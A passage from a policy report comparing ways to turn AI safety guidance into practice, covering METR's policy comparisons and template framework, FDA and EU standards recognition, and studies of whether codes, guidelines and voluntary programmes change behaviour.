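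Copying an entry therefore probably does more for compliance than it did when the repository opened. The hospital still gets no presumption of compliance, but a documented course is at least a measure that supports literacy. However, a general course might not meet the Act's more specific training requirements for those who use high-risk systems. The amending regulation also calls for the Commission and member states to help organisations exchange good practices, which the repository now helps the Commission do.

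Companies seem to value a listing despite the disclaimer. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Human centric Ikea nabs spot in European Commission's Repository of AI Literacy* (2025) treated Ikea's inclusion as an achievement. A promotional article, Security On Screen's *AI Pact's Living Repository highlights Anekanta®AI's role in AI literacy*, credited a tiny consultancy with a "pivotal role" in advancing AI literacy, although the April edition had listed the consultancy's practice as only partly rolled out. This publicity encourages organisations to contribute to a voluntary collection, but also to make their entries flattering.

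### How METR compares policies

METR avoids some of this problem by working from policies that companies have published for their own purposes. It looks for nine elements in each policy and quotes the relevant passages by element and company, usually with page numbers. The December 2025 version also quotes matching requirements from the EU code and California's SB 53. A developer writing its own threshold for cyberattacks, for example, can read its competitors' wording and the legal text together.

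METR then counts how many of the 12 policies contain each element.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
| --- | --- |
| Safeguards on the use of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 |
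| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Efforts to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements, while Cohere has the fewest, with four. SaferAI nevertheless gave none of these six companies' policies more than 34%. The results are compatible because METR counts an element as present however weak the commitment is. For instance, it credits xAI with capability thresholds, although the passage it quotes describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". SaferAI marked policies down for such tentative wording.

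The counts are therefore most informative when they are low. A developer's mention of weight security is weak evidence that it protects its weights well. But five of the 12 policies don't commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities, and this omission weakens any thresholds they set.

Such a comparison also takes a lot of work to keep current. The December 2025 version predates the frameworks that OpenAI and xAI published in 2026. Its summary still mentions "all three policies" in one place, apparently left over from an earlier edition that covered fewer companies. A developer should therefore check the quoted wording against the company's latest policy before copying it.

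### A template that marks where its clauses come from

METR also publishes a model safety framework that companies can adapt, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The August version drew mainly on the EU code, and secondarily on METR's own comparison of policies. The version of 18 November added California's SB 53 and a key that shows where each clause comes from. The key has four categories:

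- clauses from the AI Act or from the EU code's specific requirements for a framework
- clauses from the code's general requirement that a framework describe how the company assesses and reduces risk
- clauses from SB 53
- other material, including example methods, procedures for related parts of the code, and best practices

With these marks, a company that does no business in Europe can find the clauses it could consider dropping, and companies can see which sentences to review if California changes SB 53. If a company copies all the legally required clauses but removes the best practices, anyone with the template can see what the company chose not to promise.

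The second category depends on METR's interpretation. The code requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's processes, and METR takes this to include how the company will meet Commitments 2 to 6, which cover everything from finding risks to securing the model. The AI Office might accept less. A clause in the last category could be a widely used practice or just one way of doing something. The mark means that the clause doesn't come directly from the law, but it doesn't indicate whether the practice works.

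The clauses are often specific. Under the November version, a developer runs lighter tests at suitable points in a model's development, including every time the model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubles. Other possible triggers include giving the model new tools or using it for important work inside the company. METR leaves a blank where the developer can justify the triggers it chooses.

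The August version gives an example threshold for cyberattacks, which a model reaches when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have enough security to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these precautions might not be sufficient.

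METR's disclaimer became blunter between the two versions. In August it wrote only that the template did "not necessarily represent METR's view of an ideal safety framework". In November it added that it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. Signatories of the EU code commit to adopting a state-of-the-art framework, so a signatory that copied the template word for word would be relying on a document that its own publisher does not consider state of the art.

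METR has placed the template in the public domain, so a company can copy it without permission or acknowledgement. This helps a small developer with one lawyer, but it could also lead to more identical passages like those in OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks. Outsiders can learn little about either company from those passages.

### Three ways to choose an example

Anyone turning a collection into a guideline has to decide which examples to recommend. They could choose what most companies do, what the strictest company does, or what researchers have shown to reduce risk. The policies that METR quotes on biological weapons show how these rules can lead to different answers about how a developer should define the level of help with a weapon at which its model needs stronger protections.

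Most companies that METR quotes on this subject define a threshold by the kind of person the model could help. Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft all have a threshold for helping non-experts, but they describe non-experts differently. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, while G42's is someone with only introductory experience of biology. A guideline based on common practice would therefore recommend a threshold for significant help to non-experts.

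The strictest version also has to specify what the model's help is compared with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 25% can with the chatbots already on the market, and 28% can with a company's new model. The company requires stronger protections if the model adds at least ten percentage points. The model adds 18 points compared with the 2021 tools, so the company must strengthen its protections. If the comparison is with existing chatbots, the model adds only three points and the company can release it as it is. A series of small increases by different companies could then create a large danger without any of them reaching its threshold. Under the strictest-company rule, the comparison would therefore be OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's.

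The evidence rule currently picks neither, because nobody has shown that one of these definitions prevents more harm than another. A study could change that. For example, careful laboratory trials of 20 older models might show that ten of them greatly increase what novices can do. If a threshold based on written questions had caught five of those ten, and one based on carrying out laboratory procedures had caught nine with no more false alarms, the evidence would favour the second threshold. The closest real example of that threshold is one of Meta's scenarios, in which people with low or moderate skill can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The evidence rule could therefore recommend a company that neither of the other two rules had singled out.

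| Selection rule | What it picks here | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What most companies do | A threshold for help to non-experts | The whole industry may be too lax |
| What the strictest company does | A comparison with older tools | A company can be strict in one respect and lax in another |
| What has been shown to reduce risk | Nothing yet; perhaps Meta's laboratory scenario after a study like the invented one | Few practices would qualify |

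The majority rule also depends on whom the publisher counts. A majority of the 12 policies METR counts, seven, include a commitment to bring out a model's full capabilities. But METR counts only companies that have published a policy. If it included the other eight signatories of the Seoul commitments, the proportion would fall to seven in 20, which is not a majority.

The strictest-company rule has the opposite problem, since one unusual company can set the standard for everyone. That company may have made a promise it will never have to keep, or one that only a very rich developer can afford. Companies are also hard to rank by strictness. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is demanding, but its threshold covers only help that enables a novice to create a known threat. A company whose threshold also covered help with part of the work would be stricter in that respect.

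Evidence seems the best basis for choosing examples where it exists, but relying on it alone would leave a guideline nearly empty for now. It would also favour practices that are easy to measure. A developer can test a filter on a model's answers thousands of times in a week, while the value of an independent safety officer might not become clear for years. A sensible guideline would probably use common practice as a minimum and stricter examples for irreversible harms, then replace both as results come in. It should also explain why it includes each example. METR already marks where its clauses come from, and it could also mark whether each clause is common, unusually strict or supported by tests.

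### Letting experts choose

Experts can also recommend practices on their own judgment, including ones that few companies have adopted. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave. The Safe AI Forum published the paper, which has 15 contributors, on 9 November 2026.

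Kembery and colleagues justify the project on the grounds that developers around the world have begun to publish specifications, which increasingly matter for building and governing AI, and that there is little independent guidance on how to write them. They describe how a specification benefits developers and society, offer a taxonomy that developers can take ideas from, and propose ways to write and implement a specification. They also list eight open problems.

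These are good reasons for having a specification, but choosing between two ways of writing one would ideally involve a test, such as training two similar models on different specifications and comparing how they behave. Without such tests, the advice depends heavily on who is in the group. An international group may at least notice when a practice makes sense only under one country's laws. Admitting that some questions are open also helps developers see where they have to experiment.

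According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories must describe the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything). The code doesn't specify how much detail to give. GovAI bases its answer on the purpose of the description, which it takes to be helping the AI Office assess a company's protections. On that view, "the model should be careful with biology" would probably be too vague, because an official couldn't use it to tell whether a particular answer was a failure.

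Reasoning from a purpose in this way gives experts a more definite question to argue about than whether a practice is "best". It works less well when the purpose is as broad as safety for society, because people who share that aim can still disagree about almost every clause.

### Who uses the collections

There seem to be no published figures on how many developers use any of the four collections, or how often someone changes a practice after reading one. Page views would not measure such changes. The clearest documented user of METR's comparison is METR itself, which drew on it for the template.

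The public evidence on the Commission's repository is mostly anecdotal. Under the announcement of the new version, one visitor asked twice where to find the summary analysis and complained that there were too many initiatives in such a narrow area. In July 2026, another visitor who had read the analysis praised the repository for making concrete practices visible. According to this visitor, the analysis suggests that organisations with more mature AI governance also tend to have more structured training. The visitor wondered whether the training helps produce that maturity or follows from it. The pattern describes only the organisations that submitted entries. The AI Office would have to survey the repository's readers to learn whether it helps anyone else.

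## Standards recognised by regulators: US medical devices and the EU AI Act

When a regulator recognises a technical standard, it formally accepts the standard as a way to show that a product meets a legal requirement, whereas the publishers of best-practice collections don't vouch for what they list. US federal agencies began relying on outside standards informally in the 1970s, and a 1997 law required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to recognise them for medical devices, according to Epstein Becker Green's *CDRH Recognition of Consensus Standards Appears to Overlook Software* (2024). The EU is setting up a comparable system for AI, but it is behind schedule.

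### How the FDA recognises a standard

Anyone can ask the FDA to recognise a standard. Under the FDA's *Recognition and Withdrawal of Voluntary Consensus Standards* (2020), the request should name the standard, list the types of product it would apply to, and give the scientific, technical or legal case for recognising it. The agency then has 60 days to decide.

The FDA considers only standards from bodies that work by consensus. These bodies must let interested parties take part, prevent any single interest from dominating, publish their procedures and hear appeals. Consensus means general agreement, so one objector can't block a standard. The Frontier Model Forum's briefs probably wouldn't qualify, because its board is made up of representatives of its member companies.

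The FDA decides, with help from technical and clinical staff, whether to recognise all, part or none of a standard, and publishes its reasons. It generally refuses standards whose methods are scientifically unacceptable or technically infeasible, or that conflict with the law or FDA policy. In May 2026 it recognised only part of ISO 10993-1, a standard on whether a device's materials could harm the body. It left out the clause on estimating biological risk, citing a conflict, according to Freyr Solutions' *United States Revises FDA Recognition for ISO 10993-1 Medical Device Standard* (2026).

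FDA gives each accepted standard a recognition number and an information sheet in a public database, and manufacturers can use the standard immediately. FDA publishes the formal notice in the Federal Register later, usually in batches at least twice a year, according to its *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment*.

Recognition applies to one version of a standard. When a new version comes out, the FDA reviews the changes and decides whether to recognise it. If it does, it usually withdraws recognition of the old version, sometimes after a transition period in which manufacturers can use either. It sets the length of that period by weighing the harm to public health from waiting against the difficulty of switching, and it can allow no transition in an emergency. It can also withdraw recognition of a standard without recognising a replacement, as it did in February 2026 with a guinea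 pig test for contact allergies.

### What a manufacturer gains, and what it still has to prove

A manufacturer uses a recognised standard by sending the FDA a declaration of conformity, a signed statement that its device meets all the requirements of the standard. It has to finish the necessary tests before signing and can't depart from the recognised text. It can then usually send less documentation, and the review may take less time, according to the FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018). How much documentation it can leave out depends on what the standard contains.

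| What the standard contains | What the manufacturer normally sends with its declaration |
| --- | --- |
| A test method and a pass mark | Nothing more |
| A test method but no pass mark | The criteria it used and a summary of the results |
| A pass mark but no test method | Supporting documents |
| Neither | A complete test report |

Suppose a company wants to sell a feeding pump whose software learns how fast to feed each patient. The standard for feeding-tube connectors, ISO 80369-3, contains acceptance criteria, so a declaration of conformity may be enough for that part. ISO 14971, on risk management, describes a process and typically doesn't set detailed criteria, so the FDA recommends attaching a summary report with test results. Neither standard covers whether the software chooses safe feeding rates. The company has to show separately that it does, perhaps with a clinical study, and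 the FDA judges the application as a whole.

A company may also rely on a standard the FDA has not recognised, or depart from a recognised one, but then it can't file a declaration and should explain and document what it did.

The FDA can ask for the data behind a declaration at any time, and the manufacturer must keep the records for inspection. Filing a false declaration to get a device onto the market is a prohibited act, even if done unintentionally. These checks matter because the manufacturer may have done all the testing itself.

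The table can also help judge how much credit AI guidance deserves. NIST's framework would fall in the bottom row because it has no required tests or pass marks. Much of the EU code would fall in the second row because developers set their own limits. By the FDA's reasoning, a developer following either document should still have to show a regulator its results.

### A large database with little about AI

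The law firm Epstein Becker Green found 1,671 standards in the FDA's database on 20 September 2024 and 1,552 on 10 October. The FDA added two standards between those dates, so it removed about 120. The firm praised the agency's attention to new materials but thought it was spending too little time on standards for software and AI.

The 2026 notices show little sign that this has changed. In February, FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number: 065* (2026) added 31 standards, including AAMI CR515, on cybersecurity for medical devices that use machine learning. In August, FDA's *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards, Recognition List Number: 066* (2026) added 35, of which 31 concern dentistry and none concerns AI. It also gave manufacturers more time to use version 3.1 of a common system for rating software vulnerabilities, although version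 4.0 came out in 2023.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published CR515 as a "consensus report" rather than a full standard. This faster format is for subjects where practice changes quickly and evidence lags behind. In *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515* (Arnett, 2026), compliance adviser Eric Henry calls the report's list of considerations valuable, but says the format has a lower bar for review and approval. He also says the report doesn't make clear how its contents fit into companies' existing process for developing medical software. Manufacturers could therefore follow it in quite different ways.

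Henry also warns against treating recognised standards as optional just because the FDA officially does. He has seen the agency's staff cite them, or paste text from them, in letters telling companies what their applications lacked. A hastily written document could become nearly compulsory this way without anyone deciding it should.

The fast format can at least be a first step towards a fuller document. The first AI guidance the FDA recognised was a 2022 consensus report on managing the risks of machine learning in devices. By June 2023, AAMI (2023) and the British standards body BSI had expanded it into a technical report.

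### How the EU makes a harmonised standard

The FDA mostly chooses from standards that others have already written. The European Commission orders new ones to fit a particular law. For AI, the law is the part of the AI Act on high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get credit (European Commission's *AI Act*). A standard goes through five steps:

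1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it. The Commission made its first request on AI in 2023, and later revised it to match the final Act.
2. Experts draft the text in JTC 21, a joint committee of two of those bodies, CEN and CENELEC. They can write their own standard or adapt an international one.
3. National standards bodies circulate the draft for public comment and vote on it. This stage is called the enquiry.
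4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission assesses whether it meets the request.
5. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity begins only with the last step. According to the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, it applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. For example, a standard on keeping logs does not help a company show that its training data were good enough.

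The AI Act's presumption of conformity is usually worth more to a company than a declaration of conformity submitted to the FDA. The FDA reads each application and can ask for more information before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, many providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so an authority may look at the evidence only after something has gone wrong. The standard's content therefore matters more in Europe, where there may be no reviewer to notice what it leaves out.

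### One standard finished, the others late

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete all five steps, more than three years after the Commission's first request. It reached the enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

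| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Last known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | 17 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| Logging (ISO/IEC 24970) | 12 | Drafters had agreed on a text by autumn 2025, ahead of a ballot |
| Risk management | 9 | Still to come in July 2026 |
| Data governance | 10 | Still to come in July 2026 |
| Transparency and human oversight | 13 and 14 | Still to come in July 2026 |
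| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 15 | Still to come in July 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that the new standard "changes everything". That seems too strong, since Articles 9 to 15 contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems themselves, and the standards for those articles are missing. The scope of EN 18286's presumption of conformity is also slightly unclear. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the standard as intended to give a presumption for Article 17, but the Commission's request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Either way, a company with a perfect quality system would still have to work out for itself how accurate its product needs to be.

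### The new dates

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amending regulation that also softened the AI literacy duty postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates.

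Late standards were a major reason for postponing the duties, but in the regulation's preamble the European Union also cites delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing products. Together, these delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission's original proposal gave standards a more central role. The duties would have started once standards and other support were ready, or on a final date if they were still not ready by then. Parliament and the member states replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes.

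Fixed dates are probably the better choice. If a law starts when its standards are ready, drafters who want it to start later have a reason to work slowly, and some drafters work for companies that the law will bind. But with a fixed date, the law can start before its standards are ready. If the standard on accuracy is still missing in December 2027, companies will have to comply without it, again guessing what level of accuracy is enough.

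### Why ISO/IEC 42001 is not enough

Many companies already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that OpenAI and xAI cite in their frameworks. To earn one, a company must show an outside auditor that it has adopted an AI policy, assessed its risks, chosen controls and audited itself.

Suppose a certified company sells software that sorts job applications. The auditor has checked how the company is run, but hasn't established that this product treats applicants fairly. The company may also have judged the risk of unfairness partly by how it would affect the business. Under the AI Act, it has to consider harm to the applicants' health, safety and fundamental rights, even if that harm would cost the company nothing.

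The Act also requires things that a general management standard need not contain, such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities. EN 18286 covers these requirements. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) lists incident reporting, monitoring after sale, consultation on fundamental rights and estimating the effect on the people concerned. It also covers how the new standard corresponds to ISO/IEC 42001, so a company certified under ISO/IEC 42001 can probably reuse much of its paperwork. But that certificate doesn't provide the presumption of conformity, which comes from following a standard that the Commission has cited.

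### Who writes the standards, and who can read them

National standards bodies send most of JTC 21's members, who are experts from companies, consultancies, universities and government. The work is slow and mostly unpaid, so experts usually need an employer who will pay for their time. A large developer can afford this far more easily than a charity for rejected job applicants, which probably can't afford it at all. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted the members in early 2025 and found that more than half came from companies or consultancies.

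The complaint reached the European Ombudsman, who asked the Commission detailed questions about how it reviews the standards, how transparent the drafting is, and whether enough kinds of people take part. The Commission emphasised in its reply that it requests the standards and must assess each finished one positively before citing it. Defenders of the system also point out that national bodies vote, not companies, and that consumer groups and trade unions can take part with EU funding.

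These replies are only partly convincing. A national body's position tends to come from the experts who take part, and the Commission reviews a text at the end, when rejecting it would mean another long delay. Still, as with the Frontier Model Forum's guidance, excluding companies would mean losing much of what they know about how AI systems fail.

The public also has to pay to read these standards, even though they carry legal weight. The German standards body DIN (2026) sells its edition of EN 18286 from €149.80. That is trivial for a developer, but a job applicant who wants to know what a recruitment company had to do might need to buy several standards at about that price.

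In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled for two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, that had asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission had refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. But it did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to put them all online, so the bodies can still sell them.

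Standards bodies reply that sales fund their work, and that without this income they would have to rely more on membership fees, which would further favour large companies. That is a real difficulty, but public money could replace the income from the fairly small number of standards that support EU laws.

### What could carry over to frontier models

Frontier developers have no harmonised standard yet, so for now they can use the EU code to show compliance. Medical device regulation is an imperfect model for such a standard, because a hip implant changes little from year to year while methods of testing AI can change within months. Several parts of the FDA's system would still be useful.

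Partial recognition looks the most promising. A regulator could accept a document's method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but reject the clause that lets each developer decide how much help is too much. Companies could then contribute what they know about testing without setting the acceptable level of risk. The FDA similarly recognised only part of ISO 10993-1.

The FDA also recommends testing the final, finished device, and asks manufacturers to justify testing anything else. For AI, that would mean testing the version that the public will use, with its tools and safeguards. HHS, the FDA's parent department, reports that a scheme for accrediting testing laboratories became permanent in September 2023, after a pilot. The scheme is meant to give the FDA more confidence in the results it receives. A similar scheme for AI might help with the auditors that the White House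 accord's signatories have to hire.

Speed is harder to copy because the 60-day limit applies only to recognition, and writing the standard beforehand can take years. A consensus report is faster but can be less clear, as CR515 shows. One solution would be to put lasting requirements in the standard and keep current methods in an annex, which experts could replace every few months. The standard could require, for instance, that testers draw out as much ability as a skilled attacker could. Recognition of each annex could lapse unless the regulator renewed it, whereas the FDA has to decide to withdraw a standard.

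When a standard changes, a device that the FDA has already cleared stays cleared. This rule should not apply to AI models, because a new testing method can make a model more dangerous as well as better understood. Suppose a model solves 30% of the hacking problems in the recognised test, where the limit is 50%. Three months after release, researchers find a way of prompting the model that raises its score to 60%. Attackers can use the new prompts too, whereas a better wear test for hip implants doesn't make the implants already in patients wear out faster. The developer should have to test the model again.

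The FDA has a more suitable tool for planned changes. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in December 2024, a manufacturer can get agreement in advance to specified changes in a device's AI software. A frontier developer might similarly agree in advance that it can release minor updates without a full new assessment, provided it repeats the main tests and no score rises by more than two points. This would suit monthly updates to an existing model much better than a new generation, whose abilities nobody can specify beforehand.

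Recognising standards works for medical devices partly because the FDA can keep a product off the market. Manufacturers want to file declarations of conformity because they need the agency's permission and want it sooner. A frontier developer needs no such permission under American law, and in Europe it can send its report to the AI Office on the day of release. Recognition would therefore have to offer developers another benefit, such as a shorter report to the AI Office or some protection in court.

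## Tests of whether published guidance changes behaviour

Unlike the FDA, most publishers of AI guidance can't keep a product off the market, so they rely on developers to read and follow it. The scores for safety frameworks and for the 2023 White House commitments don't show whether guidance changes what developers do. Researchers have tested the effect of guidance more directly in other fields, among programmers, doctors and chemical companies.

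Guidance can fail for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Reason | How it might look at an AI developer | What might help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not known | The engineer who runs a test has never seen the guidance on testing | Getting it to the right person at the right time |
| Not understood | The engineer has read "sufficient time" and can't tell whether four days is enough | Numbers and worked examples |
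| Not affordable | A start-up can't pay for ten outside testers | Subsidies, shared services or a cheaper alternative |
| Not wanted | The company could follow the guidance, but a rival is about to release a better model | Audits, penalties or rewards |

### Programmers and a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, offers its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether the code changes decisions by giving 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals with at least five years' experience. Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum.

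Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. McNamara and colleagues told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

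The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars emit less during emissions tests than on the road. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would have written software to evade the test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

Random assignment rules out the possibility that more ethical people chose to read the code. But with about 50 professionals in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 27 percentage points or more, so it would probably have missed a 10-point difference. It also measured intentions instead of conduct, and the general appeal to ethics given to the comparison group may have had some effect of its own. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions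 when people had a code, while others found no significant effect.

Participants had the code in front of them, so ignorance of it can't explain the result. Ignorance might still matter in ordinary work, because only 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code. In the experiment, participants either did not see how broad principles applied to the dilemmas or did not want to do what the principles implied.

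None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This slightly favours the first explanation. McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign knowledge of the scandal, so the difference may arise because students who follow the news are more careful. Still, the result gives some support to putting real cases and worked examples in AI guidance.

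### Where programmers find their examples

In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Acar, Backes and colleagues tested more practical guidance by asking 54 Android developers to write security-related code under time pressure. One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only books, and another only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. A fourth group could use anything. According to the University of Maryland's page about the project, developers who used Stack Overflow did worse on security than those who used the official documentation. But they produced more code that worked.

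The official documentation was therefore safer but harder to use in the time allowed. This suggests that people had trouble understanding it, or at least understanding it quickly. A programmer with a deadline, or an engineer preparing a model for release, will tend to choose the source that gives a working answer. Developers might choose guidance on testing more often if it came with ready-to-run software. However, every group in the experiment had some source to consult, so the results can't show how much publishing the documentation achieved.

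Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, re-ranked Google's search results so that secure code examples appeared higher. Participants who used the altered search wrote more secure code. This study comes closest to testing the first reason for failure, because good examples already existed but people tend to use whatever they find first. Publishers of AI guidance could apply the same idea by building good practice into the default settings of popular testing tools.

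### Doctors and clinical guidelines

Medicine has the most trials, because doctors have been receiving written guidelines for decades and researchers can count how many patients get the recommended treatment. *Effectiveness and efficiency of guideline dissemination and implementation strategies* (Grimshaw, Thomas and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 235 studies of many ways to put guidelines into practice. *Is evidence-based implementation of evidence-based care possible?* (Grimshaw and Eccles, 2004) summarised those studies and reported a median improvement of 10 percentage points, which would mean, for example, that about 70 of every 100 patients got the right treatment instead of 60.

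Most publishers of AI guidance do something closer to distributing printed materials. *Comparing a Mobile Decision Support System Versus the Use of Printed Materials* reports that the 2004 review found a median improvement of 8.1 percentage points for printed materials alone, with results ranging from 3.6 to 17.0. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found smaller effects. It has updated its review of printed materials several times, and later papers cite different medians. *Improving stroke prevention therapy for patients with atrial fibrillation in primary care* gives 4.3 percentage points, and *Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* gives 2.

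| What doctors received | Median improvement (percentage points) | Patients treated correctly per 100, if 60 were before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any method, 2004 review | 10 | 70 |
| Printed materials alone, 2004 review | 8.1 | 68 |
| Printed materials alone, higher Cochrane figure | 4.3 | 64 |
| Printed materials alone, lower Cochrane figure | 2 | 62 |

Individual results ranged from eight fewer patients per hundred to nearly ten more, around the median of 4.3 points. Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues (2015) were more pessimistic in *What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials*, which examined the effect on primary care physicians. The overview *‘It depends’* summarises their conclusion as no effect on knowledge, behaviour or patients' health.

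Many of the studies assigned doctors or whole practices at random, so they largely avoid the problem of keener doctors choosing to read the guidelines. Their main weakness is that most did not report how patients fared. This was true of 91% of the studies in the Cochrane review, according to *Scoping review of toolkits as a knowledge translation strategy in health*. One English trial shows why this matters. Researchers gave some of 42 family physicians a step-by-step guide to treating high blood pressure in diabetic patients. Those physicians prescribed higher doses and saw their patients more often, but their patients' blood pressure was no better controlled. An AI developer could likewise run more tests because of guidance without making its models any safer.

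These trials mostly test the first two reasons for failure. A doctor can learn from a leaflet what a treatment is and when to use it, but the leaflet doesn't pay for the treatment or change the doctor's incentives. Grimshaw and Eccles found that campaigns combining several methods seemed no more effective than those using one.

Unlike many doctors, frontier developers usually hear about new guidance, because they employ lawyers and policy staff who read it closely. But a developer that spends another month testing might lose business to a rival, a risk doctors rarely face when they prescribe the right drug. The medical results probably apply better to the thousands of smaller companies that build products on other companies' models.

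A gain of ten percentage points is also worth more in medicine than in AI development, because each correctly treated patient benefits whatever happens to the others. If one careless AI company could cause a catastrophe, preventing it depends on all of them taking care. Suppose ten developers each have a 60% chance of following a precaution, independently of the others. The chance that all ten follow it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If guidance raises each developer's chance to 70%, the chance that all ten follow it is still only 2.8%.

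### A voluntary programme without sanctions

Researchers can rarely make a random half of an industry join a voluntary programme, the way they can send a guideline to a random half of a group of doctors, so they usually have to study the companies that chose to join. If careful companies are more likely to join, members will look better than non-members even if the programme does nothing. This selection bias can also make members look worse, when companies with poor records join to improve their image.

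The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a useful case because it resembled today's safety frameworks. The industry's main trade association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction" in waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle satisfy it by using less office paper. Members also assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

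In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The data came from reports of toxic emissions that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and type would normally emit. They then calculated

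relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

and adjusted the result so that they could compare different kinds of factory. On this measure a large factory that emits 500 units when its peers emit 600 is cleaner than a small one that emits 120 when its peers emit 100.

Members polluted more than comparable companies at the start, so comparing emissions alone would have been unfair to the programme. King and Lenox instead compared how fast companies improved. After allowing for each company's size, public profile, initial pollution and concentration on chemicals, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

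King and Lenox also ran a stricter check that compared each company with itself over time, which removes constant differences between companies, such as a habit of reporting emissions more fully. The gap between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But the check could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The safest reading is that membership did not help, and the evidence that it did harm is weak.

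Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a simpler study could easily have reached the opposite conclusion, and the association could have cited its members' progress as proof of success. The programme may also have put more pressure on non-members by drawing attention to them. If so, some of its benefit went to the comparison group, and the study understated the programme's effect.

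Lack of will is the most plausible explanation for the result, since members had the codes, attended workshops on applying them, and tended to be large companies. King and Lenox suggest that some joined so that they could cite their membership as evidence of care after an accident. An AI developer could use a published safety framework in the same way.

Their findings apply only to the early version of Responsible Care. By 2002 the association had replaced the original codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later said that such programmes apparently need clear and impartial evaluation of compliance to work, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

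Nobody could currently repeat this study on AI developers. King and Lenox relied on a public record of each factory's emissions, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. There is no equivalent record of how often each AI company's models cause harm or escape their controls.

### A voluntary standard with outside audits

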